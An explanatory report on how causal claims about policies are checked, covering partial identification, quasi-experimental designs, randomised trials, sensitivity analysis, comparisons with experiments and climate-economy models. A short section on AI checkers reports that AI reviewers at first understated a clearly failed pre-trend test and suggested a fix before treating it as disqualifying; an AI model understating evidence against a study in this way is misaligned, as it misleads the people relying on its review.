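The course could therefore have lowered the share of people with jobs by as much as 40 percentage points or raised it by as much as 60. This range always has a width of 1, or 100 percentage points. If a share *p* of people enrol, not knowing how the others would have done with the course adds 1 − *p* to the width, and not knowing how the trainees would have done without it adds *p*. With no data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But as Tabarrok (2008) shows in *Manski Bounds*, the range always includes zero, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the course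 helps or harms.

Assumptions narrow the range:

| Added assumption | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 0 to 0.6 |
| Trainees would do at least as well as the others if all took the course, and also if none did | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Both of these | 0 to 0.2 |
| Enrolment is unrelated to people's potential outcomes | exactly 0.2 |

An assumption can also be relaxed by degrees, as *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (2017) proposes. Suppose half of all people would have a job whether or not they took the course, and the other half would not have one either way. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second enrol, then 60 percent of trainees and 40 percent of the others will have jobs. This matches the data, even though the course does nothing. So if people's job prospects can move their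 chance of enrolling by up to 10 percentage points from the average of 50 percent, the course could raise employment by anywhere from 0 to about 33 percentage points. The data don't show how much job prospects affect enrolment, but readers can judge whether 10 points is plausible.

Different assumptions can reverse a conclusion. Tabarrok describes data on 13,197 young offenders in Utah that Manski and Daniel Nagin used. Judges sent 11 percent of the offenders to residential treatment, and 77 percent of that group reoffended within two years, compared with 59 percent of the others. The treatment may have made them worse, or judges may have sent the worst offenders there.

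Manski and Nagin tried two assumptions about the judges. With each, they also assumed that the court district affects who gets residential treatment but not how well it works. If judges choose whatever makes reoffending least likely, residential treatment raises reoffending by 2 to 6 percentage points among those with at least two earlier referrals. If judges send the worst offenders to residential treatment, it lowers reoffending in this group by 11 to 62 points.

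### The assumptions behind four common designs

Most studies make assumptions strong enough to produce a single estimate. Some compare trainees with other people who match them on measured traits such as age and schooling. Others use an instrumental variable, which affects whether people enrol but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in other people's earnings from the change in the trainees' earnings. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as an admission score of 50.

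In the table, *X* stands for the measured characteristics, *Z* for the instrument and *S* for the score. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the course.

| Design | Identification assumption | What the data can show | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured controls | Among people with the same measured characteristics, enrolment is unrelated to potential outcomes: (*Y*(0), *Y*(1)) ⊥ *D* ∣ *X* | Whether each type of trainee has similar non-trainees to compare with | Differences nobody measured, such as ambition |
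| Instrumental variable | The instrument changes enrolment, but average potential outcomes are the same at all its values: E[*Y*(*d*) ∣ *Z*] = E[*Y*(*d*)] for *d* = 0 and 1 | Whether enrolment changes with the instrument | Whether the instrument is linked to outcomes in some other way |
| Difference-in-differences | Without the course, both groups' averages would have changed equally: E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) ∣ *D* = 1] = E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) ∣ *D* = 0] | Whether the groups moved together in earlier years | How the trainees' earnings would have changed afterwards |
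| Regression discontinuity | Average potential outcomes don't jump at the cut-off *c*: E[*Y*(*d*) ∣ *S* = *s*] is continuous at *s* = *c* for *d* = 0 and 1 | Whether the number of people or their measured characteristics jump there | Whether anything unmeasured jumps there |

Tests of the visible consequences can refute some of these assumptions, but a design can pass them and still be wrong.

Distance from the training centre might serve as an instrument. Suppose half of the people live near the centre and 80 percent of them enrol, compared with 20 percent of those who live far away. If, in both areas, 60 percent of trainees and 40 percent of others have jobs, overall employment is 56 percent near the centre and 44 percent far from it. Dividing the 12-point gap in employment by the 60-point gap in enrolment gives an effect of 0.2. This is the average effect on people who enrol only if they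 live nearby, provided that living nearby never discourages anyone from enrolling.

Without that last condition, the instrument still narrows Manski's range. Most people near the centre enrolled, and their outcomes show that between 48 and 68 percent of people would have a job if everyone took the course. Few people far away enrolled, and their outcomes show that between 32 and 52 percent would have one if nobody took it. The effect is therefore between −0.04 and 0.36. But if the centre is in the middle of town, close to most employers, living nearby would help people find work even without the course, and these bounds would not hold.

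In difference-in-differences, the problem is often timing. People who join training programmes have often had a recent fall in wages, as Deaton and Cartwright (2018) note in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*. Suppose trainees' average wage falls from 21,000 to 18,000 dollars before the course and then returns to 21,000, while other people's average wage rises from 19,000 to 20,000. The estimated effect of the course is 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 dollars. Researchers can see the earlier fall in the data, but they can't see whether the trainees' wages would have recovered without the course.

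Regression discontinuity can be more convincing because researchers know the rule that decided who got a place. Raudenbush (2018), in *On randomized experimentation in education*, describes studies that compared children just old enough for a new preschool programme with children just too young. Some also made the same comparison in years without the programme. Raudenbush considers this nearly as good as random assignment. But regression discontinuity measures the effect only near the cut-off. The result for applicants who scored 50 may not apply to those who scored 20, and data on people near the cut-off cannot show whether it does.

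### What random assignment changes

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 1,000 places and officials choose among them by lottery. Ambitious people may be more likely to apply, but among the applicants, ambition has no influence on who wins. The selection bias is therefore zero on average across all possible draws.

The key assumption is now about a procedure that officials can document. A checker can ask whether they closed the list of applicants before the draw, how they produced the random numbers, and whether the places went to the winners. If the officials drew the winners with a computer program and published its code and starting number, anyone can repeat the draw. Cook (2018), in *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met if single random assignment experiments*, agrees that researchers can largely check whether they chose a correct random procedure and carried it out.

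The word "randomised" in a paper is not enough to show that patients were allocated randomly. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (2009) found that most of the studies that reported random allocation had not used it. Most of the authors had misunderstood the term.

A documented draw also lets researchers calculate a p-value with hardly any other assumptions, using a method proposed by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Suppose six people apply for three places on the course, and the three winners later have the three highest earnings. The draw could have chosen three people from the six in 20 ways. If the course had no effect on anyone, all six would have earned the same whoever won, and only one of the 20 draws would have put the three highest earners on the course. The p-value is 1/20, or 5 percent. This tests the claim that the course had no effect on anyone, which is stronger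 than the claim that its average effect was zero.

### What a trial's records leave open

People drop out of trials. Suppose researchers lose track of 10 percent of the lottery's winners and 20 percent of its losers, and 60 percent of the remaining winners and 40 percent of the remaining losers have jobs. The records don't show whether the missing people found jobs. The employment rate could therefore be anywhere from 54 to 64 percent among all the winners and from 32 to 52 percent among all the losers, so the effect is between 2 and 32 percentage points. The width of this range is the sum of the two dropout rates. If half of each group disappeared, the range would be 100 points wide, as wide as with no lottery at all.

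People in a trial can also affect each other's outcomes. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 200 applicants for the course, and half of the applicants win places by lottery. If employers prefer trained people, 60 winners and 40 losers might get jobs. The trial would then show an effect of 20 percentage points, although 100 people would have found work without the course. Standard methods assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and a lottery doesn't guarantee this. Lafférs and Mellace (2020), in *Identification of the average treatment effect when SUTVA is violated*, calculate the share of people for whom the assumption can fail before researchers can no longer tell whether an effect is positive or negative. Raudenbush notes that education trials usually assign whole classes or schools, which reduces such spillovers.

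Behaviour may change for other reasons too. Cook mentions that people who miss out on the course may become discouraged or try harder to compensate, and that administrators may give them extra help. In each case, the difference between the groups is no longer the effect of the course alone.

The result of a trial may not hold for other people or places. A trial in 79 Tennessee schools randomly assigned teachers and pupils to small or large classes, and found that small classes improved learning. Partly because of this, California spent about a billion dollars to reduce class sizes, but people came to regard the effort as a failure. According to Raudenbush, random assignment had made teachers' average skills similar in Tennessee's small and large classes, whereas California had to hire many new and apparently unskilled teachers. Richer districts also seem to have lured good teachers away from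 poorer ones. Even a perfect record of the random assignment in Tennessee couldn't have ruled out these problems in California.

### Deaton and Cartwright's criticism

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that people trust randomised trials too much. They object to a World Bank manual that treats a trial's estimate as the true impact. Randomisation balances the groups only on average over many imaginary draws. In any single draw, the people assigned to treatment may happen to be more ambitious than the others. They compare an unbiased method to an archer who misses two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half.

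Stephen Senn (2018) replied in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* that trials don't need perfect balance, because the standard error already allows for imbalance, including in things nobody measured. If earnings have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars and each group has 1,000 people, researchers can calculate from the file that the standard error is about 450 dollars. They can't detect the selection bias in world B with any such calculation. Senn's argument is convincing on this point, and Deaton and Cartwright accept that imbalance doesn't invalidate the standard error.

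They also argue that standard errors are often calculated badly. They cite a study by Alwyn Young that used Fisher's method to reanalyse 53 economics papers on randomised trials. Between 30 and 40 percent of the individual estimates originally reported as significant no longer were. A checker with the data can find this kind of mistake, so it is less of a problem for trials than an assumption nobody can test.

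In a simulation by Deaton and Cartwright, a treatment helps a few people enormously but has an average effect of zero in the population. With 25 people in each group, a standard test wrongly detected an average effect 14 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent. In Senn's simulation, the rate was 4 percent. He suspects that the results differ because his treatment had no effect on anyone, while theirs had a nonzero average effect in the samples drawn. Senn is interested in the treatment's effect on the people in the trial, but a ministry usually has to decide for a larger population, so the higher error rate matters to it.

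Other replies accept much of the criticism but defend trials as better than the alternatives. Raudenbush agrees that applying results elsewhere takes theory and judgement. But he says that when researchers set up a new programme without random assignment, the assumption that the groups are comparable is almost always questionable. In *Comments On: Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, Imbens (2018) credits growing attention to identification, including the use of experiments, with greatly improving empirical economics since the 1980s.

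Deaton and Cartwright argue that each study has to be judged on its merits, since every method has assumptions and a trial's are not always the easiest to meet. A trial that loses half of its participants may well be less informative than a comparison based on tax records that cover everybody. They concede that trials need little prior knowledge, which is an advantage in "persuading distrustful audiences". A sceptic checking a study with a well-documented lottery still has to worry about dropout, interference and whether the result applies to other populations, but doesn't have to trust a claim that the people who enrolled were no more ambitious than the rest.

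## Partial tests of causal assumptions and how well they work

When treatment wasn't assigned at random, the data can't confirm the assumption behind a causal estimate, but they can sometimes contradict it. A checker can also work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Four checks that can refute but not confirm

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups' earnings would have changed equally without the course. Researchers usually test this by looking at the years before the course. They take the last of those years as a baseline and compare the earnings gap between the groups in each earlier year with the baseline gap. Suppose trainees earned 1,000 dollars less than other people in the baseline year and 1,600 dollars less two years before that. They were already catching up by about 300 dollars a year, so part of any later gain may not be due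 to the course. Even if the gap was steady, something else could have changed it in the year of the course, such as a new factory in the trainees' part of town.

How much a failed test counts against an assumption depends on exactly what researchers assume. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) points out that if they assume the groups move together in every year, a changing gap between the groups before the policy directly contradicts that assumption. If they assume it only from the baseline year onwards, the changing gap is indirect evidence against it.

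A placebo test runs the same analysis on an outcome that the policy can't have affected. The course can't change what people earned before it began, so an "effect" of 800 dollars on those earnings means the groups already differed. Passing the test is informative only if the placebo outcome depends on the same hidden traits as the real one. Groups with the same average height, for example, could still differ in ambition.

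For instrumental variables, the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived a test in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*. Suppose 72 percent of people who live near the training centre take the course and then have a job, while 54 percent of those who live far away take it and then have no job. If distance affects jobs only through the course, and people in the two areas are otherwise alike, then at least 72 percent of people would have a job after the course and at least 54 percent would not. That adds up to 126 percent, which is impossible. In general, for each treatment *d*,

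Σ_*y* max_*z* P(*D* = *d*, *Y* = *y* ∣ *Z* = *z*) ≤ 1

where *Y* is the outcome and *Z* the instrument. In the earlier example, 80 percent of people near the centre enrolled and 60 percent of trainees had jobs, which gives 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. Those data pass, and they would pass even if living near the centre helped people find work in other ways. *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012) adds that the test misses some detectable violations when the instrument has three values. If the treatment is continuous, such as hours of training, a valid instrument places no restriction on the data, so there is nothing to test.

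Toru Kitagawa published a stricter test in 2015. It also assumes that living nearby never discourages anyone from enrolling, so living closer can only add trainees. The share of people who take the course and end up jobless must then be at least as high near the centre as far from it. If the share is 20 percent nearby and 25 percent far away, at least one assumption is false, even though Pearl's sum may be well below 1, but the test doesn't show which.

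In a regression discontinuity study, researchers count the people just above and just below the cut-off. Suppose applicants need 50 points, and 400 of them score 48 or 49 while 600 score 50 or 51. If each person were equally likely to land on either side, a split this uneven would almost never happen. Perhaps some applicants who fell short persuaded an examiner to add a point, and people who do that may be unusually ambitious. The uneven split could also be harmless, if examiners prefer round numbers. Equal counts would be some evidence against cheating, but they wouldn't rule out a second benefit, such as a travel allowance, that also starts at 50 points.

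### How often tests of earlier trends miss a problem

Economists rely heavily on the trend test. For *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Jonathan Roth searched three leading journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with a graph of this kind. The data were unavailable for 43, and 15 more were unsuitable for other reasons, which left 12. None of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

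Roth simulated data resembling each paper's, with a steady difference in trends between the groups. A simulated study passed the test if no single earlier year differed significantly from the baseline. Even when the difference was large enough to be detected 80 percent of the time, the resulting bias was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect. In the worst case, a difference the test detected half the time produced a bias larger than the estimated effect, and the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time.

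To see why, suppose the course does nothing, but the gap between trainees and other people is shrinking by 980 dollars a year anyway. Researchers have data for the baseline year, the year before it and the year after it. Each change in the gap has a standard error of 500 dollars, so 980 dollars is 1.96 standard errors, and each change is statistically significant half the time. The test of the earlier change therefore misses the trend half the time, and the later change makes the useless course appear to have a significant effect half the time instead of 5 percent of the time.

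Keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. If trainees' measured earnings happen to be too low in the baseline year, the earlier rise looks smaller and the later rise looks larger. Such a study is more likely to pass and exaggerates the effect more. If the chance errors in the three years are independent and equally large, the average estimate among studies that pass is about 1,180 dollars instead of 980. In Roth's simulations of trends that the test detected half the time, selection added as much as 48 percent to the bias in the average effect. Selection shifted the estimates in the same direction as the original bias in 10 of the 12 papers.

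These 12 papers may not be typical, because journals may prefer papers that pass, and a weak test is easier to pass. The simulations also assume a steady difference in trends. The test would do worse if the difference grew faster and faster, and better if it levelled off.

If the groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel without the policy, reporting only the studies that pass the test does little harm. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that the confidence intervals are then still valid, though wider than necessary. It also proposes dropping groups for which this assumption is doubtful. If ten towns opened training centres and two did so just after a factory closed, researchers would report the effect only for the other eight, which makes the result more credible but means it covers fewer people.

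*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes testing whether earlier trends are equivalent within a chosen margin, so that a small, noisy study fails instead of passing. In data from a 2004 study of police and crime, these tests cast doubt on effects that may have come from trends too small for the usual test to detect.

*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) defends preliminary tests that use such a margin. When the data pass the test, the paper's confidence intervals are valid in large samples, provided that earlier violations below the margin are followed by later ones that are no worse. This condition is still an assumption about earnings nobody can observe.

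### How wrong an assumption would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts by accepting that an assumption may be false. Its most famous use was in the dispute over smoking. Smokers had roughly nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but some scientists suspected that a hidden trait made people both smoke and develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smoking were harmless, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of a trait so closely tied to smoking. If 10 percent of non-smokers had the trait, at least 90 percent of smokers would need it. If 12 percent of non-smokers had it, it could not fully explain the difference in risk even if every smoker had it.

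The E-value, introduced by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, extends this argument. If a hidden trait is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies people's risk by *b*, it can produce a risk ratio of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). When *b* is very large this is close to *a*, which is Cornfield's result. Setting *a* and *b* equal and solving gives the formula in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*:

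E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the observed risk ratio, inverted first if it is below 1. For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A trait that is 3.41 times as common in the treated group and multiplies the risk by 3.41 could explain the whole result, but a trait with two weaker links could not.

In the job-training example, 60 percent of trainees and 40 percent of other people have jobs, a ratio of 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.37. Suppose the course does nothing, but all the trainees are ambitious and only 42 percent of the others are. If 60 percent of ambitious people and 25 percent of unambitious people find jobs, the data will look almost the same as in the example.

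Critics object that the E-value adds no information, because anyone can calculate it from the risk ratio. It also has no natural threshold. An E-value of 2.37 is reassuring only if no plausible trait has links that strong. The single number can mislead, since a trait with links of 1.8 and 4 would also explain a risk ratio of 1.5. The E-value covers only confounding, not biases such as bad measurement or dropout.

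In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that authors can misuse the measure and recommend reporting guidelines. They also cite a review of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 of which did not discuss unmeasured confounding. The critics are right that an E-value can't show that a result is sound. But a low one is a useful warning, and a sceptic can use a high one to see how strong a trait they need to name. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether such a trait exists.

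Ashesh Rambachan and Roth developed a similar approach for difference-in-differences. Suppose the gap between trainees and other people never changed by more than 300 dollars in a year before the course, and the estimated effect a year after the baseline is 1,000 dollars. If the gap would have changed by no more than 300 dollars in that year without the course, the true effect is between 700 and 1,300 dollars, ignoring chance error. The effect could be zero only if that change were at least 3.3 times as large as the largest earlier one. Over two years, the changes could add up to 600 dollars, so the same estimate would give a range of 400 to 1,600 dollars. The 300 dollars comes from the data, but readers have to decide what multiple of it is plausible.

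### LaLonde's comparison with an experiment

Researchers can also test a method by using it to estimate an effect that an experiment has already measured. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986, and *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes what followed. The National Supported Work programme offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former offenders and school dropouts, and allocated places at random. In LaLonde's sample, the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

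LaLonde then replaced the random control group with people from two national surveys, to see whether the standard methods of the time would find the same effects. They mostly didn't. Many estimates were large and negative, and the estimates varied widely between methods. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to help choose the right one. The survey groups were also very different from the trainees. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, and the men in the two surveys about $14,000 and $19,000.

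In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results. They used only men whose 1974 earnings were also known, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees. They compared the trainees with survey members who had a similar propensity score, which is the estimated chance of joining the programme given age, schooling, past earnings and other measured traits. Their estimates were close to the experimental result of 1,794 dollars for this smaller group. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that the success did not carry over to LaLonde's original sample.

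Imbens and Xu applied ten estimators, most of them modern, to Dehejia and Wahba's data. With the first survey, all the adjusted estimates were positive and several were close to 1,794 dollars. With the second, they ranged from 4 to 2,420 dollars. Restricting the comparison to men with close counterparts in the other group brought the estimates closer together. But with the second survey they agreed on a negative effect, while the experiment gave 306 dollars for the corresponding sample. The estimates were too imprecise for this difference to be statistically significant. Agreement between methods is not evidence that they are right, because they can all share the same false assumption.

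A placebo test used 1975 earnings, from before the course began, as the outcome. With the survey data, all the estimators found large negative "effects", whereas the experimental data gave results near zero. The test failed for both surveys, including the one that gave roughly the right answer in the main analysis. One possible reason is that the main analysis adjusted for 1975 earnings and the placebo test couldn't. Without the experiment, researchers would have had good reason to distrust both surveys and no way of knowing that one of them was close.

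### Advertising and medicines

Measuring more traits doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used data from 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They tried to recover the experimental results by comparing people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't. With a machine-learning method, the estimated median increase from advertising was 83, 58 and 24 percent for three types of outcome. With a matching method, it was 173, 176 and 64 percent. Since both methods estimated the same effects, at least one must have been far off. Gordon and colleagues concluded that neither could reliably estimate a campaign's effect.

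Studies of medicines have done better. In RCT-DUPLICATE, described in Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), researchers used American insurance records to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. For each trial, they looked for patients in the records who would have qualified, and matched those starting one treatment with similar patients starting the other. They tried to balance the two groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered every plan before analysing the outcomes.

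The LEADER trial found that a diabetes drug lowered the rate of cardiovascular events by 13 percent. In the raw insurance data, patients on the drug had a 43 percent lower rate, but after matching the difference was 18 percent, close to the trial's result. Another diabetes trial, SAVOR-TIMI, found no difference, but the insurance data showed a 19 percent lower rate. Because the data covered so many patients, the confidence interval was narrow, at 14 to 24 percent, even though the estimate was wrong. The team also imitated two trials before their results were public, and both estimates were close to the results.

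Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 such pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE:

| Pairs of studies | Number | Correlation between the results | Differences small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75 percent |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88 percent |
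| RCT-DUPLICATE, others | 16 | 0.53 | 69 percent |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79 percent |
| 2026 review, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87 percent |

The last column uses a generous standard, because two imprecise results can differ a lot by chance. RCT-DUPLICATE also chose trials that looked possible to imitate, and defined "close" only after the analyses.

The successes differed from the failures mostly in how well the records could reproduce the trial's question. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, found that three differences accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance in 29 of the pairs. Some trials began treatment in hospital, which insurance claims don't record. Some made patients stop an existing medicine when they joined, which rarely happens in ordinary care. Some drugs work slowly,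 and patients outside trials often stop taking them early. In such cases the trial and the insurance study may both be correct answers to slightly different questions.

Observational studies can agree well with trials on average even when single studies have large errors. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 earlier reviews and found that observational estimates were typically about 8 percent lower than those from trials. But 43 percent of the comparisons showed what it classed as an extreme difference. A ministry with one observational study can't tell from the average whether its estimate would differ that much from a trial's.

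The two groups in a job-training study may also differ much more from the start than those in many drug studies. Doctors often choose between two similar drugs for patients with the same illness, so the patients on each drug are fairly alike, but a job-training study compares people who take a course with people who don't. A closer equivalent would be to compare trainees with people who applied for a different course at the same centre, though that would measure the effect of one course relative to the other.

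### Can AI judge identification assumptions?

AI checkers do well on the CRED benchmark, but judging whether two groups are comparable requires knowing how people ended up in each group.

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a checker for difference-in-differences studies built using OpenAI's GPT-4o. ARGUS assesses whether a paper reports enough evidence for its assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true. In tests on short invented studies, it caught 89 percent of the flaws that the researchers had written into the text, but only 45 percent of those they had made by deleting evidence. When it missed a deletion, it reported that it couldn't find a relevant passage. On five real papers, 25 of its 33 ratings were harsher than those of two human readers, and none were milder.

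Other models behaved differently in the same system. Claude Opus 4.8 caught all the flaws written into the text, but in 18 of 22 comparisons it also flagged the version without the flaw. It was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a version with the flaw as one without it, so its flags are very weak evidence of a flaw.

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, gave 174 causal questions with real datasets to GPT-5.3. The model named the right type of design for 81 percent but got every detail right for only 38 percent. Some mistakes were about terminology, such as the wrong technical name for the effect at a cut-off. Others would matter more in practice. In 42 cases the model left out variables that the analysis had to adjust for, and in 24 it treated a study as a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment".

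In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out whole studies. Experts judged the causal design credible in 31 of 100 studies that it ran alone, and in 65 of 100 when fixed code did the calculations and a person had to approve the question, the design and publication. One study, of health insurance in rural China, clearly failed a test of earlier trends. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem and suggested that restricting the sample might fix it. After further rounds of review, they treated it as a reason not to publish, and the person in charge refused to approve the study.

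Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the scores are probably out of date. A more lasting problem is that these tests compare a model with a textbook, a published design or expert opinion, any of which can be wrong about the same unseen differences. Experiments provide a better standard. A model could read the plans of observational studies, predict which results would match those of randomised trials not yet published, and be scored on what the trials found.

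## Cost-benefit analyses, budget scores and climate-economy models

Randomised trials have confirmed the results of some observational studies of medicines. But nobody can run a trial of a ten-year tax law, or wait a century to find out how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide did. Governments estimate such effects with a model, a set of equations that turns assumptions about the world into a forecast or a price. Anyone who has the equations can check the calculation, but most of the disagreement is not about the calculation.

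### Four checks on one number

Cost-benefit analysis adds up what a policy gives people and subtracts what it costs them, counting later money as worth less than money today. Suppose a place on the job-training course costs $4,000 and raises a trainee's earnings by $1,000 a year for five years, starting a year from now. At a rate of 3 percent a year, the five gains are worth $4,580 today, so the net benefit is $580 per place. There are four things to check:

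| Check | Example of a different answer | Net benefit | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | none, if the sum is right | $580 | a minute with a spreadsheet |
| Inputs | the gain lasts four years instead of five | −$283 | following trainees for years |
| Structure | a fifth of the gain comes from jobs that other people lose | −$336 | a study of the whole local job market |
| Value judgements | a dollar for a poor trainee counts as much as $1.50 for a taxpayer | $2,870 | no data can settle it |

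Checking the arithmetic shows that $580 follows from the stated model and inputs, but not whether the model and inputs are right. This check takes far less work than any of the other three, and a sceptic who stops there has learned very little about whether the course is worth paying for.

The inputs include a causal effect, so checking them involves all the difficulties of checking a causal study. The model's structure is harder to check, because the checker has to think of what the model leaves out. A checker can at most find the value judgements and show how much they affect the result.

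### Can anyone verify a model?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, if verifying means showing that it is true. That is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the symbols have fixed meanings and nothing from outside can interfere. Someone may be able to verify the mathematics in a groundwater model, but the model also requires data on how easily water flows through the rock at every point. Engineers can drill only a limited number of holes to measure this, and they would have to dig up all the rock to know it perfectly.

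A good fit with past data doesn't solve this, because different models can fit equally well and errors can cancel. If the training course raises earnings by $1,000 a year for five years, a model that assumes $1,250 a year for four years gives the same total of $5,000. An evaluator who checked only the total would accept the wrong model, and a ministry that used it to predict earnings in the fifth year would miss the $1,000 gain.

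Some hydrologists divide their data in two, tune the model on the first part and "verify" it on the second. Oreskes and colleagues argue that the model almost always needs more tuning at the second step, which makes that step part of the tuning. They also cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers later compared with what happened, and none had predicted it accurately. They add that the same limits no doubt apply to economic models. They think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions and for challenging what people already believe.

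Modellers disagree about how much this matters. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validating a model essential and others considered it impossible. A common reply to Oreskes and colleagues is that a model doesn't have to be true, only good enough for a stated purpose, and people can test that. Modellers working on a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada took this view, and their stated purpose was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate.

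The reply is good when the purpose sets a tolerance for error and there are past forecasts to score. A treasury that needs to forecast next year's tax revenue to within 5 percent can check how often its model has been that accurate, but nobody can do this for a model of economic damage in 2125.

### Discounting damage a century away

If money grows at a rate *r* each year, a sum *X* that arrives in *t* years is worth *X*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. For one trillion dollars of damage 100 years from now, this gives:

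| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | $138 billion |
| 3 percent | $52 billion |
| 7 percent | $1.2 billion |

A $20 billion project that prevents the damage is well worth its cost at a discount rate of 2 or 3 percent and a waste of money at 7 percent. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the result depends on the choice of rate, and the US government has used all three. In 2003 the White House told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration switched to 2 percent in 2023, and the Trump administration returned to the 2003 guidance in 2025.

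Economists often break the rate down with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, *g* is how fast people are getting richer, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they do. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, a quarter as much.

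In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent for *δ*, 1 for *η* and 1.3 percent for growth, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used 1.5 percent for *δ* and 2 for *η*, which gives a rate of 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent. The trillion dollars of damage is worth $249 billion today at Stern's rate and under $5 billion at Nordhaus's.

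People in 2125 will know whose growth forecast was closer, but that won't settle the dispute over *δ*. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later, while Nordhaus wanted a rate consistent with the returns people demand on their savings. Market data can show those returns, but the returns mostly reflect how people weigh their own present against their own future. Whether the same rate should apply to harm that one generation does to another is an ethical question.

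### How DICE puts a price on carbon

Nordhaus's model DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy) is one of the best-known models that link the economy to the climate. In simplified form, each period works like this:

1. Output depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*: *Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7.
2. Emissions are *σ*(1 − *μ*)*Y*, where *σ* is the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output and *μ* is the share of emissions that people avoid.
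3. Emissions add to the carbon in the air, and temperature follows. Doubling the carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by about 3°C.
4. Warming of *T* degrees destroys a share of output. In the 2016 version the share is 0.236 × *T*² percent, or about 2.1 percent at 3°C and 8.5 percent at 6°C.
5. People spend part of the remaining output on cutting emissions, consume part and invest the rest, which sets the capital for the next period.

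A computer can search for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest discounted welfare. It can also calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To do this, it runs the model twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions, and discounts the difference in damage.

A rough version can be calculated by hand. Suppose the world is 3°C warmer and produces $200 trillion a year. A billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide would warm it by roughly 0.00045°C. By the formula in step 4, this would reduce output by another 0.00064 percent, or about $1.27 billion a year, which is $1.27 per tonne. If the loss continued at that level forever, its value today would be $1.27 divided by the discount rate, which is $18 per tonne at 7 percent, $42 at 3 percent and $64 at 2 percent.

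Replacing the square in step 4 with a cube, with the coefficient chosen so that damage at 3°C is still 2.1 percent, raises damage at 6°C from 8.5 to 17 percent. It also raises the cost per tonne at a 3 percent rate from $42 to $64, as much as lowering the rate to 2 percent does. At 1°C the two curves differ by only about 0.16 percent of output, which is very hard to detect among everything else that affects an economy. Oreskes and colleagues describe this problem, in which two models agree closely where there are data but disagree in the range that matters for policy.

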